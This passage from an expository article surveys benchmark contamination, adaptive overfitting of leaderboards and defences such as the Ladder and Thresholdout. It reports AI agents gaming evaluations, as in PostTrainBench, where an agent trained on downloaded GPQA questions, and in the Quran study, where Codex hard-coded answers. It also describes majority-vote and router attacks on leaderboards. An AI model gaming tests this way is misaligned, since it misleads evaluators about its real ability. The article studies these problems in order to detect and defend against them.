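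Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model with 70% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points but is unlikely to explain one of 8. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both tests.

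If leaked questions caused the drops, the affected models should assign unusually high probability to GSM8K's text. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's probability of generating the test questions with its drop and found a rank correlation of 0.36, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the drops. (The paper's summary gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would mean a stronger link, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself.)

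Several models do not fit that explanation. One of the most overfitted, a version of Mistral trained with a reward model for mathematics, did not assign especially high probability to the test text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about the correct solutions. Llemma, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text high probability but had almost no drop. They also suggest that some developers may have trained on very similar problems, or chosen among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Choosing by score would be ordinary adaptive reuse, and the bound can't rule it out as the cause. An average gap of 8 points on 1,319 items requires only 17 nats, which is less information than three exact scores can carry.

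*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cautions that the new problems might also be harder in some way that the matching missed. A general difference in difficulty is hard to reconcile with the leading models' results, but extra difficulty could have affected weaker models more.

The leading models' gaps may be small because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and its developers probably did not clean the data for that model alone. A high score also leaves less room for inflation, since a model that solves 95% of fresh problems can't score more than 5 points higher on public ones.

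GSM1k can no longer provide a clean check on new models because anyone can now download its problems from Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

### How large the gap can get

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately trained small, older language models on public test sets. They used the ten tests, including GSM8K, in a compact version of Stanford University's HELM. A version of BART with 139 million parameters, trained on nine of the tests, beat the best score on HELM's leaderboard on all nine. It scored 99.4% on GSM8K, where the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 95.6%. On the tenth test, OpenBookQA, it scored zero, compared with the leader's 97.2%.

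That score of zero understates the model's ability. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would get about a quarter right, and the model probably failed to answer in the required form. A different test also can't measure an adaptivity gap, which requires fresh items of the kind the model trained on.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing this. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about the same as those that had never seen the test. With around a hundred, they scored nearly perfectly. The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. On both versions, the contaminated models did no better than the others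 and almost every score was zero, so their scores on the original problems came almost entirely from memorised text.

These models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than current leading models, so the number of copies needed may differ for those models. Larger models gained more from a given number of copies. More training on other text and more random word choice both weakened the effect. These results help explain how a model like Llemma could train on a few test problems without a visible gain.

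The small gaps on Kaggle are therefore weak evidence about public language benchmarks. Kaggle participants had strong reasons to raise their scores and made tens of thousands of attempts, but they could learn about the answers only through their scores. ImageNet is an intermediate case. Its validation labels were public, but developers normally trained on separate images, so the labels influenced their models mainly through scores. A language model's training data may contain the test items themselves. The gap then depends on how often the items appear in the data, how developers train the model, and which problems it could have solved anyway. In the studies above, the gap ranges from about zero for the best models on GSM8K to nearly 100 points for Schaeffer and colleagues' most contaminated models.

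### Fresh questions for newer models

The best models scored above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024, so researchers turned to harder questions. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after they took place. They compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions a year, using human participants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 questions than this comparison predicted, which the researchers regard as a strong sign of contamination.

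With so few questions, however, the difference between two years has a standard error of up to 10 points. Many models deviate in the same direction, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same 60 questions. If the 2024 questions happened to suit language models better than they suited people, every model would have benefited.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for the same kind of inflation in AIME 2025 once its questions were public. They used MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, to predict how well each model should do, and fitted the equation

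logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β·logit(MATH-500 score) + γ·L,

where L is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for earlier ones, and the logit of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)). If later models had benefited from seeing the AIME questions, γ should be positive. For 90 models, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude that there is no clear sign of inflation, though a modest amount is possible.

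This test can err in either direction. All the models came out after MATH-500, so if the later ones had also memorised more of MATH-500, the prediction for AIME would be too high and would hide some contamination. A real improvement on hard problems in 2025 could also raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores and look like contamination.

The most reassuring evidence about recent models comes from tests whose questions are regularly replaced. The MathArena team now writes questions from new research papers, usually every month, and retires each edition after three months. The team's paper *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's results on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent", but gives no figure. The August 2026 edition of the final-answer test had 57 questions, so for a model with 80% accuracy, the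 difference between two such editions has a standard error of about 7 points. Consistent results across many models and months make a large gap between scores before and after release unlikely, but a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

Two other studies found little effect. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested models on 272 university-level proof problems. Five leading models averaged 1.7 points higher on problems whose solutions researchers found online, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of them. *EternalMath* (2026) compared problems from papers published before and after December 2025, a common cutoff for training data at the time, and found only a negligible drop on the newer problems. Neither comparison is as controlled as Kaggle's, because nobody assigned problems to the two groups at random. Problems with published solutions may be easier or harder than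 the rest for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Contamination remains common in other models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for those items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

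The fall in a model's score when leaked problems get no credit overstates the score's inflation, since the model might have solved some of them anyway. But the change in ranking is a reason not to assume that inflation cancels out when models are compared. In the Delft experiment, every design had the same 30 chances to exploit the test set. Developers who train on different web text don't have equal chances, and they may not know which of their rivals' models were trained on the answers.

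## Automated research agents: measuring the information channel directly

The studies of ImageNet and Kaggle had to infer how much developers had learned from the test, because nobody can erase a researcher's memory of past scores and run the search again. That experiment is possible with AI research agents, which are language models that write a training script, run it, read the score and revise the script, sometimes hundreds of times. Researchers can start a second copy of the agent that has the same general knowledge but no record of the first copy's work. The second copy learns about the earlier run only from the instructions researchers give it, so they can count how many bits of information it receives.

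In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues tested whether reuse does little harm because successful strategies have short descriptions, using fresh agents in place of Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert. All the agents were copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. Their scores came from a validation set, which stood in for a leaderboard's test set. The researchers later checked those scores against a separate holdout set that no agent ever saw.

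### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

The first experiment limited what could pass from a finished search to a new model.

1. An "explorer" agent tries to improve a model and sees the validation score after each attempt. Every new best score is a checkpoint.
2. For each checkpoint, a "compressor" agent reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the strategy in at most 64 tokens, then in at most 32. A token is a word or part of a word. Software cuts off anything over the limit.
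3. A fresh "reproducer" agent gets this prompt and the training data, and builds a model. It has no validation data and none of the explorer's code, and its instructions forbid it to search for better settings.
4. The researchers score the rebuilt model on the validation and holdout sets.

One prompt for classifying the sentiment of film reviews names a small pretrained language model and lists its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings. A prompt for a text-prediction model is written in shorthand and starts "12L 768 6h128", which means a network with 12 layers, a width of 768 and six attention heads of size 128.

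| Dataset | Task | Validation items | Checkpoints rebuilt from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | Predict from US survey data whether someone earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene Expression | Classify synthetic data with 20,000 features | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Classify the sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
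| WikiText-103 | Predict the next piece of text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

The reproducers succeeded at 38 of 41 checkpoints, both with 32 tokens and with 64. Success meant a validation result no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. This standard is lenient for accurate models. If the explorer gets 94% right, a rebuilt model that gets 90% right passes, although it makes two thirds more mistakes.

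As a control, the researchers gave reproducers an empty prompt on six of the datasets, three times each. The resulting models performed about as well as the explorer's first attempt. On Gene Expression they averaged 62%, while agents that could search reached about 75%, so the prompt mattered there. But on Folktables and SST-2, the empty prompt gave 79% and 91%, and the best models found by searching scored about 82% and 94%. Those differences are within the 5% margin, so the eight successes on these two datasets are little evidence that the prompts conveyed the strategy. They do fit the broader hypothesis, since most of the accuracy was available without feedback from the validation set.

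### What a short prompt guarantees

The bound for this experiment uses the same counting argument as Arora and Zhang's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 100,000³² possible prompts of 32 tokens. If the reproducer knows nothing else about the validation items, then at 95% confidence,

gap ≤ √((32·ln 100,000 + ln 40)/(2n)).

The bound is about 19 points for 5,000 items and about 6 points for the 50,000 items of Folktables. It is loose because it gives a string of random tokens the same probability as a sensible recipe. A 32-token prompt therefore counts as 531 bits, somewhat more than Arora and Zhang's shortest description of ResNet-152. Bertran and colleagues suggest using a language model's own probabilities as the reference in a PAC-Bayesian bound, so that predictable prompts would count as fewer bits. They have not done this yet, and the reduction might be small for shorthand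 like the WikiText prompt.

This guarantee covers only the rebuilt model. Suppose an explorer's model scores 82% and the rebuilt one scores 81% on the same validation items. The theorem limits how far the 81% can be from the rebuilt model's population accuracy, but it gives no limit for the explorer's 82%. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this. The similar scores suggest that the explorer's strategy was simple, but they don't prove that the 82% is accurate.

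The holdout scores are more direct evidence about the explorers. These scores stayed close to the validation scores throughout the search on all eight datasets, even though the explorers could respond to exact scores.

These experiments do not establish that successful strategies in machine learning are generally short. Each training run lasted five to ten minutes on a graphics processor, which favours simple recipes. Nobody has tried to rebuild a leading language model from 32 tokens, and such a model depends on many more decisions about data and training.

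### One bit of feedback per submission

In the second experiment, the explorer agent learned only whether each model it submitted during its search had beaten the best so far. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which also publishes a rounded score for each new best.

Bertran and colleagues ran each task three times with exact scores and three times with one-bit replies. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit replies did as well on the holdout set as those with exact scores, or slightly better. The researchers attribute this to the agents mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

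One-bit replies also make it possible to prove a bound for the explorer's own models. The researchers decided beforehand to stop after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever came first. The proof counts the possible records of improvement.

1. Fix the training data and all the agent's random choices. Each possible sequence of replies then leads to one model, whatever the validation items are.
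2. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. For the model that makes improvement number j, the other j − 1 improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions. The number of possible sequences, with "no improvement" filled in after that model, is N_j = C(49, j−1), the number of ways to choose j − 1 things from 49.
3. Hoeffding's inequality for N_j fixed models limits the chance of an error above ε to 2N_j·exp(−2nε²).
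4. Divide the permitted failure probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements, and solve for ε:

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j/δ_j)/(2n)), where δ_j = 0.05/7.

With 5,000 items, the half-width of the confidence interval is 2.4 points for the first improvement, where N_j is 1, and 4.7 points for the seventh, where N_j is about 14 million.

There are about 16 million possible sequences of replies, so the replies carry at most 16.6 nats of mutual information. The bound √(I/(2n)) therefore limits the average gap to 4.1 points. Fifty exact scores on 5,000 items could carry 426 nats, which would allow an average gap of 21 points.

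Bertran and colleagues narrow the intervals by replacing Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case of 50% accuracy. If p̂ is the score, the new interval contains every population accuracy p for which

n·[p̂·ln(p̂/p) + (1−p̂)·ln((1−p̂)/(1−p))] ≤ ln(2N_j/δ_j).

The left-hand side grows faster with the distance between p̂ and p when p̂ is close to 0 or 1, so accurate models get narrower intervals. The table shows the half-widths for the last improvement on the five classification datasets. The other three datasets are not scored simply by the fraction of correct answers, so the researchers gave no such intervals for them.

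| Dataset | Improvements | Final score | Half-width from Hoeffding | Narrower half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Expression | 7 | 74.9% | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Folktables | 7 | 81.9% | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| SST-2 | 4 | 94.3% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 7 | 66.0% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 93.9% | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |

The measured gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points, all within these limits. The largest gap must come from one of the three datasets with a half-width of at least 2 points, so it is at least three quarters of what the bound allows. It is also at least four times the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which is under half a point on all five datasets. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and part of it may be a real adaptivity gap.

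All the intervals hold at once, so they can also confirm gains. Suppose a search on Folktables raises the score from 78.4% to 81.9%, both typical for that dataset. The half-widths are about 0.6 points at the start and 1.2 at the end, so at least 1.7 points of the 3.5-point gain are real. This works only if the researchers fix the limits on submissions and improvements in advance. If they picked the limits after seeing the results, the count of possible sequences would be too low.

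### A test designed to fail

If a high score comes from memorised validation items, a fresh agent with a short prompt should not be able to reproduce it. To test this, Bertran and colleagues tried to make agents overfit. They told explorers that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise validation accuracy, and gave them the validation items with the answers. For several datasets they also used a much smaller validation set (200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels.

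At first the validation, holdout and rebuilt scores usually rose together. The agents soon began to train on the validation items, some by fine-tuning a finished model on them and others by mixing them into the training data. After an agent did this, its validation score kept rising, while its holdout and rebuilt scores stalled or fell.

The researchers counted a checkpoint as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10% better than its holdout result, in relative terms. They flagged a checkpoint if its validation result was more than 5% better than the result of a model rebuilt from a 128-token prompt. Of 102 checkpoints, 38 were overfitted, and the method flagged all of them. It also flagged 6 of the other 64. A false alarm can occur when a legitimate strategy is too complicated to describe in 128 tokens, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove overfitting.

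The perfect detection rate applies to a crude kind of overfitting. The reproducers had no validation data, so they could not reproduce it even if the prompt described how. The 10% threshold is also high. A model with a validation score of 80% counts as overfitted only if its holdout score is below 72.7%, but inflation on most leaderboards is a few points or less. An agent that picked a lucky random seed after seeing hundreds of exact scores might gain one point, which would be too small to detect with the 5% margin. Bertran and colleagues say they did not intend to model every subtle form of overuse.

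### What the language model already knows

Both bounds apply only if all the information the final model gets about the validation set comes through the channel the researchers control, either the short prompt or the one-bit replies. A language model may also get information from its training data, which can include the validation items or years of papers about them. Unlike Arora and Zhang's expert, Claude learned from text written long after CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were released, so a short phrase such as "VGG-style CNN" may convey more about those datasets than its length suggests.

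This channel need not be wide to matter. An average gap of 5 points on 5,000 items requires only 25 nats, or 36 bits.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the agents' prior knowledge had much effect. The explorers improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, and the rebuilt models got worse when the prompts were very short. Both observations suggest that the agents did not have the best strategy beforehand, but they could still have had some useful information about the validation items. For ImageNet, the researchers also barred pretrained models, in case the images had been in those models' training data.

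They also cite the small gaps between validation and holdout scores, but this comparison can miss memorisation. For most of the datasets, they made the two sets by randomly splitting one standard evaluation set. A language model that has memorised part of that evaluation set has probably memorised items in both sets. Both scores would then be too high by about the same amount, and the gap between them would stay near zero.

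Gene Expression largely avoids the problem because its data are synthetic. All four of its checkpoints could be rebuilt from 32 tokens, and the empty prompt did much worse than the search, so Gene Expression is probably the cleanest of the eight cases. Bertran and colleagues concede that their results do not fully settle the issue and recommend new datasets collected after the language model's training ended.

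Other work shows that the worry is realistic. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which any method that learned only from the examples in its prompt would score about zero against a dataset's original labels. Eight conventional methods scored zero, but a language model almost perfectly recovered the original labels of two classic datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers. Both datasets are small and appear in many tutorials, so memorising their labels is much easier than memorising 25,000 ImageNet labels.

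Agents can also fetch public test items themselves. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve language models, an automated audit raised 23 contamination flags involving five agents. One agent downloaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science test, and trained on ten copies of them. This would not appear in an agent's feedback log, so researchers also need to control the agent's files and internet access.

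A new agent can also start with information from earlier runs. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two commercial coding agents write software that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. In one run, the agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history. In two others, the agent saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project with no history. Bertran and colleagues also gave each reproducer a separate directory, without the validation data or the program that calculates validation scores.

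The Quran study also suggests that feedback affects whether agents hard-code answers. At first, the error report printed the correct answer for every item the software got wrong. OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program in each of three runs, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote none. Askarbekuly and colleagues then hid the answers, added a held-out test, told the agents about it and isolated the runs. Codex stopped hard-coding verse numbers, but the researchers made all four changes together, so they can't tell which one was responsible.

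### Testing each gain separately

The September 2026 follow-up *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues) applies the counting argument to gains in a system that improves itself in rounds. In each round an agent proposes K changes, and the system adopts at most one. Under the paper's method, REUSE, the agent learns only which change the system adopted, if any. The system adopts a change only after a statistical test on the items that exactly one of the two versions (with and without the change) gets right, so items on which they agree add no noise.

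Suppose the system has adopted p changes before round t. There are C(t−1, p)·K^p ways this could have happened, and each leads to different candidates. REUSE therefore divides the permitted error α among all of them, and each comparison gets

δ = α·w·v/(C(t−1, p)·K^(p+1)),

where w = 1/(t(t+1)) and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). These weights keep the total below α however long the search lasts, so nobody has to fix the number of rounds beforehand. With probability at least 1 − α, every change the system adopts is then a real improvement.

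This certainty makes small gains hard to detect. If two versions disagree on a share d of n items, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n). For example, suppose d = 10%, α = 5% and each round has eight candidates. In round 50, after three earlier adoptions, a change has to be about 2.6 points better to be reliably detected on 10,000 items, or 5.7 points better on 2,000.

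Sun and colleagues argue that earlier methods, including the one-bit feedback of Bertran and colleagues, ignore what the decisions themselves reveal. That criticism seems wrong about the one-bit bound, which counts every possible sequence of replies. REUSE does add a direct test of each gain and allows for choosing among several candidates in a round.

In their experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types, for 200 rounds. With 2,000 test items, a simple rule that always adopted the best-scoring change made about 390 adoptions over 30 runs, and 75 of these adoptions brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 items. REUSE made about 96 adoptions, all of which brought improvement on the separate set.

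Yet the simple rule's final programs were just as good, with accuracy on the separate set up 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. The reused items overstated the total gain by only 0.43 points, and by 0.15 points when there were 10,000 items. Most of the total gain was real, even though nearly a fifth of the individual steps on 2,000 items were false.

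## Deliberate overfitting and leaderboards with several criteria

When developers and AI agents could learn about a test only through its scores, they inflated those scores by a few points at most, far less than the worst-case rate of √(k/n) allows. An attacker can reach that rate using only published scores, without a model or any knowledge of the subject.

### The majority-vote attack

The attack that Blum and Hardt describe works on a test of n yes/no items with hidden answers.

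1. Submit k answer sheets filled in by coin flips.
2. Keep the sheets that score above 50%.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the kept sheets give, and submit the result.

Each kept sheet has, by luck, slightly more right answers than wrong ones. The sheets are independent, so a vote among them amplifies this small advantage. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) also uses the sheets that score below 50%, by reversing all their answers, which makes the growth rate easy to derive.

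1. A random sheet's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). On average, a normal variable is 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so after the reversals each sheet is right on a given item with probability ½ + 0.4/√n.
2. If k sheets vote on an item, the average number of right votes is 0.4k/√n above half. The standard deviation of that number is about √k/2, so the lead is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations.
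3. The majority is therefore right with probability Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. When k is much smaller than n, this is about ½ + 0.32√(k/n).

The lead grows in proportion to k and the noise only in proportion to √k, which is why the false advantage grows as √k.

With 500 items and 100 sheets, the sheets' scores are on average 1.8 points away from 50%, so after the reversals they average 51.8%. Of the 100 votes on an item, an average of 51.8 are right, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority vote is therefore right on about 64% of the items, although it would get 50% on fresh ones. The best single sheet would score only 55.6%. With 400 sheets, the majority vote scores 76%. For 1,000 items and 1,000 sheets, the formula gives 79%, and Zheng's simulated attack reached about 80%.

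This attack uses only one bit from each score, whether it is above or below 50%. The transcript therefore carries at most k·ln 2 nats, and the bound √(I/(2n)) becomes 0.59√(k/n). With k = 100 sheets and n = 500 items, the bound is 26 percentage points, less than twice the true gap of 14. For a leaderboard that reports every score, no better proof could remove the bound's √(k/n) growth.

Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the published scores are wrong by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For 500 items, that is 4.5 percentage points. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which introduces a far smaller error. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of a Kaggle competition, 4,000 of the 12,000 answers determined the public score, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The attacker's final submission scored well above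 chance on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000.

Hiding the scores and publishing only exact ranks doesn't prevent deliberate overfitting either. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who submits a random answer sheet from one, changes a single answer, and submits the new sheet from the other. The ranks show which sheet is better. The attacker then changes another answer in the better sheet and submits it from the lower-ranked account to see whether that account overtakes the other. Each submission reveals one answer, so about 500 submissions are enough for a perfect score on 500 items.

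### Adding noise to every score

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that if a leaderboard reports every score and the published values stay very close to the actual test scores, no method can keep the error below the order of √(k/n) for k submissions on a test set of n examples, where k is at most n. Organisers who want to report every score with less error therefore have to publish values that match the test scores less closely.

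Differential privacy, developed to protect people's records in databases, helps determine how much noise is enough. A leaderboard is ε-differentially private if replacing any one test item multiplies the probability of any particular feedback by at most e^ε. This limits overfitting because the developers would have been almost as likely to build the same model if a fresh item had replaced any one test item. Their model is therefore at most e^ε times as likely to get that test item right as to get a fresh item right. On average, its test score exceeds its accuracy on fresh items by at most e^ε − 1, or about ε when ε is small.

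Suppose we add random noise with standard deviation s to each of k scores. Under a slightly looser definition of privacy that ignores very unlikely outcomes, ε is roughly √k/(sn). More noise lowers ε but makes the scores less accurate. The total error, s + √k/(sn), is smallest when s is k^(1/4)/√n, and is then of the same order as s. For CIFAR-10, where √(k/n) was more than 100 points, k^(1/4)/√n is 11 points, again leaving out constants.

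For a fixed error, the number of test items therefore has to grow as √k instead of k, and no method can improve on this growth in general. According to Allouah and Duchi's summary of known results, estimating k adaptively chosen quantities to within ε takes at least about √k/ε items, and the best practical methods need about √k/ε². Nobody has closed the gap between these bounds.

### The reusable holdout

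A defence can use up less of the test set by giving new information only when an analyst has overfitted. Dwork and colleagues built such a defence, Thresholdout. The analyst can study a training set freely, but a program controls access to a separate holdout set and handles each model as follows.

1. Calculate the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, report the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted much.
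3. Otherwise, report the holdout accuracy with added noise and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The number of models an analyst can check this way may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them overfit. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*, a post on Google's research blog, that the number of uses can grow roughly as the square of the number of holdout items.

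Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with a coin-flip label and 10,000 meaningless features. Their simulated analyst kept features that seemed to predict the labels in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the classifier essentially did not overfit to the holdout set. In a second experiment, 20 features carried real information, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

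The settings in this experiment were looser than the proof requires. If an analyst checks 100 models and at most ten of them overfit, the paper's theorem requires about 55 million holdout items for a 95% probability that every answer is within 5 points. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

Their other method, SparseValidate, reports only whether each check failed. A run of 100 checks with at most ten failures can produce 19 trillion different transcripts. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 6,900 items are enough to keep the final model's gap below 5 points with 95% probability. But the analyst gets no corrected accuracy for a model that fails.

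### The Shaky Ladder

The original Ladder resists the majority-vote attack because random submissions soon stop setting records, so the attacker stops getting feedback. Hardt's 2017 paper describes the shifted majority attack, which gets around this. The attacker must know the answers to some items. They first get these wrong on purpose, then correct a few more with each submission while guessing the rest at random. Each submission then sets a record, and its published score shows how well the random guesses did.

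Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise both when it compares a submission with the record and when it publishes a new record. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its error is n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder. With n = 10,000 test items, these are 2.5 and 4.6 percentage points. Hardt also proves that a leaderboard cannot improve on n^(−1/3) if its published records stay close to the actual test scores.

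In Hardt's simulations, noise with three times the standard deviation of the sampling error was enough to neutralise most of the attack. This divides each sheet's advantage by about √10, so in the 500-item example, the vote of 100 sheets would score 4.5 points above chance instead of 14. The attacker would need about ten times as many submissions to get back to 14. But the noise would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

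### Why leaderboards seldom use these defences

That much noise would hide gains as small as those on SWE-bench Verified, which were typically under a point in 2025, and few developers would submit to such a leaderboard.

Reporting a score only when it clearly beats the previous best also requires a large test set. Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about 1,000 items for a precision of 10 points and a million for a precision of 1 point. The error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts one person controls, so someone with eight accounts can double it.

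Thresholdout has further problems on a public leaderboard. It compares test accuracy with training accuracy, but developers of language models don't share a training set. It also stops answering queries when its budget runs out, so one careless team could shut down the leaderboard for everybody.

Organisers have little reason to accept these drawbacks when a competition is honest. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality competition, only a few places in the top ten changed. Organisers can also decide the winner on items whose scores they never reported during the competition, as Kaggle does and *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends. But a permanent benchmark has no closing date, so its organisers would need new hidden items for each final ranking.

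### More than one way to be best

Many benchmarks now report several results for each model, such as accuracy on different tasks, safety or cost. Users can weight these criteria differently, and each weighting produces its own ranking. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi examined how this affects the Ladder's protection, which depends on record scores being rare.

In Allouah and Duchi's setup, a model has d error rates, one for each criterion. After each submission, a user chooses how to weight the criteria, and the leaderboard reports only the lowest weighted error so far. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, they prove the following.

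- If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of test items needed grows as log k, as it does for models fixed in advance.
- Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the number of items needed grows as √k, as it does when a leaderboard has to answer every adaptive question.
- Between these cases, the cost of adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

The number of criteria needed for the √k rate is small because log k increases by only a constant when the number of submissions, k, doubles.

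The explanation depends on how many submissions can become best in turn. Suppose three models have these error rates on two tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% |

With equal weights, the second model's average error is 40% and the first model's is 50%, so the second sets a record by 10 points. For a user who cares only about task 2, the third model then sets a record by 30 points. If the leaderboard had always used equal weights, the third model's average error of 50% would not have set a record and would have revealed almost nothing.

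Frontier capacity is the largest number of profiles that can successively become best by a margin of at least γ, each under some permitted weighting. Formally, it is the length of the longest sequence b₁, …, b_m in which each profile b_t after the first has a permitted weighting w_t such that w_t·(b_s − b_t) ≥ γ for every earlier profile b_s. With one criterion and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is 11, because each new record must lower the error by at least 10 points. With ten criteria that users can consult only one at a time, it is 101. If users can combine criteria in any proportions, it can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

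High capacity makes the majority-vote attack possible again. The attacker prepares a sequence of profiles, each of which will be best under a known weighting, and mixes a little random guessing into each one. Every submission sets a record, so the leaderboard publishes its value. The attacker then subtracts the known part to get the score of the random guesses. Publishing only the winner's name doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can submit pairs of models and find the hidden score by binary search.

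Allouah and Duchi simulated this with 2,000 items and 4,096 submissions. With 36 criteria, the leaderboard could reveal how lucky each random guesser had been. The error at the 90th percentile of repeated runs was more than four times as large as on a leaderboard with one fixed weighting.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a list of profiles and works as follows.

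1. For each submission, find the weighting under which it improves most on the list.
2. Add noise to that improvement and compare it with a margin.
3. If it passes, add a noisy copy of the submission's profile to the list. Otherwise, leave the list unchanged.
4. Use only the list to work out the best value under the weighting a user requests.

The first step has to consider every weighting of the tasks, not just the current user's. Suppose the list contains a model that makes no errors on task 1 and gets everything wrong on task 2, and a new model does the reverse. The new model is useless to someone who cares only about task 1, but the next user may care only about task 2 and would find it perfect.

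The number of items the Frontier Ladder needs grows roughly with the square root of the frontier capacity, and only logarithmically with the number of submissions. These growth rates do not yet give a practical leaderboard. For two criteria and an error of 10 points, the proof's general limit allows about 160,000 additions to the list. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler mechanism could work at realistic sizes.

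### An attack on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on archived results from four collections of language-model tests. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite come from Stanford's HELM project, LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models with downloadable weights. The attack combines two existing models.

1. Use a separate set of items to choose two models that are strong on different items. For HELM Capabilities, these were xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3.
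2. Build thousands of routers. A router sends each prompt to one of the two models, and here coin flips decide which.
3. Submit all the routers and note what the leaderboard reveals.
4. Keep the routers that the feedback shows to be lucky, and build a final router that sends each prompt to the model most of them chose.

Only the final router depends on the feedback. On fresh prompts its choices are no better than coin flips, so its expected score is halfway between those of the two models.

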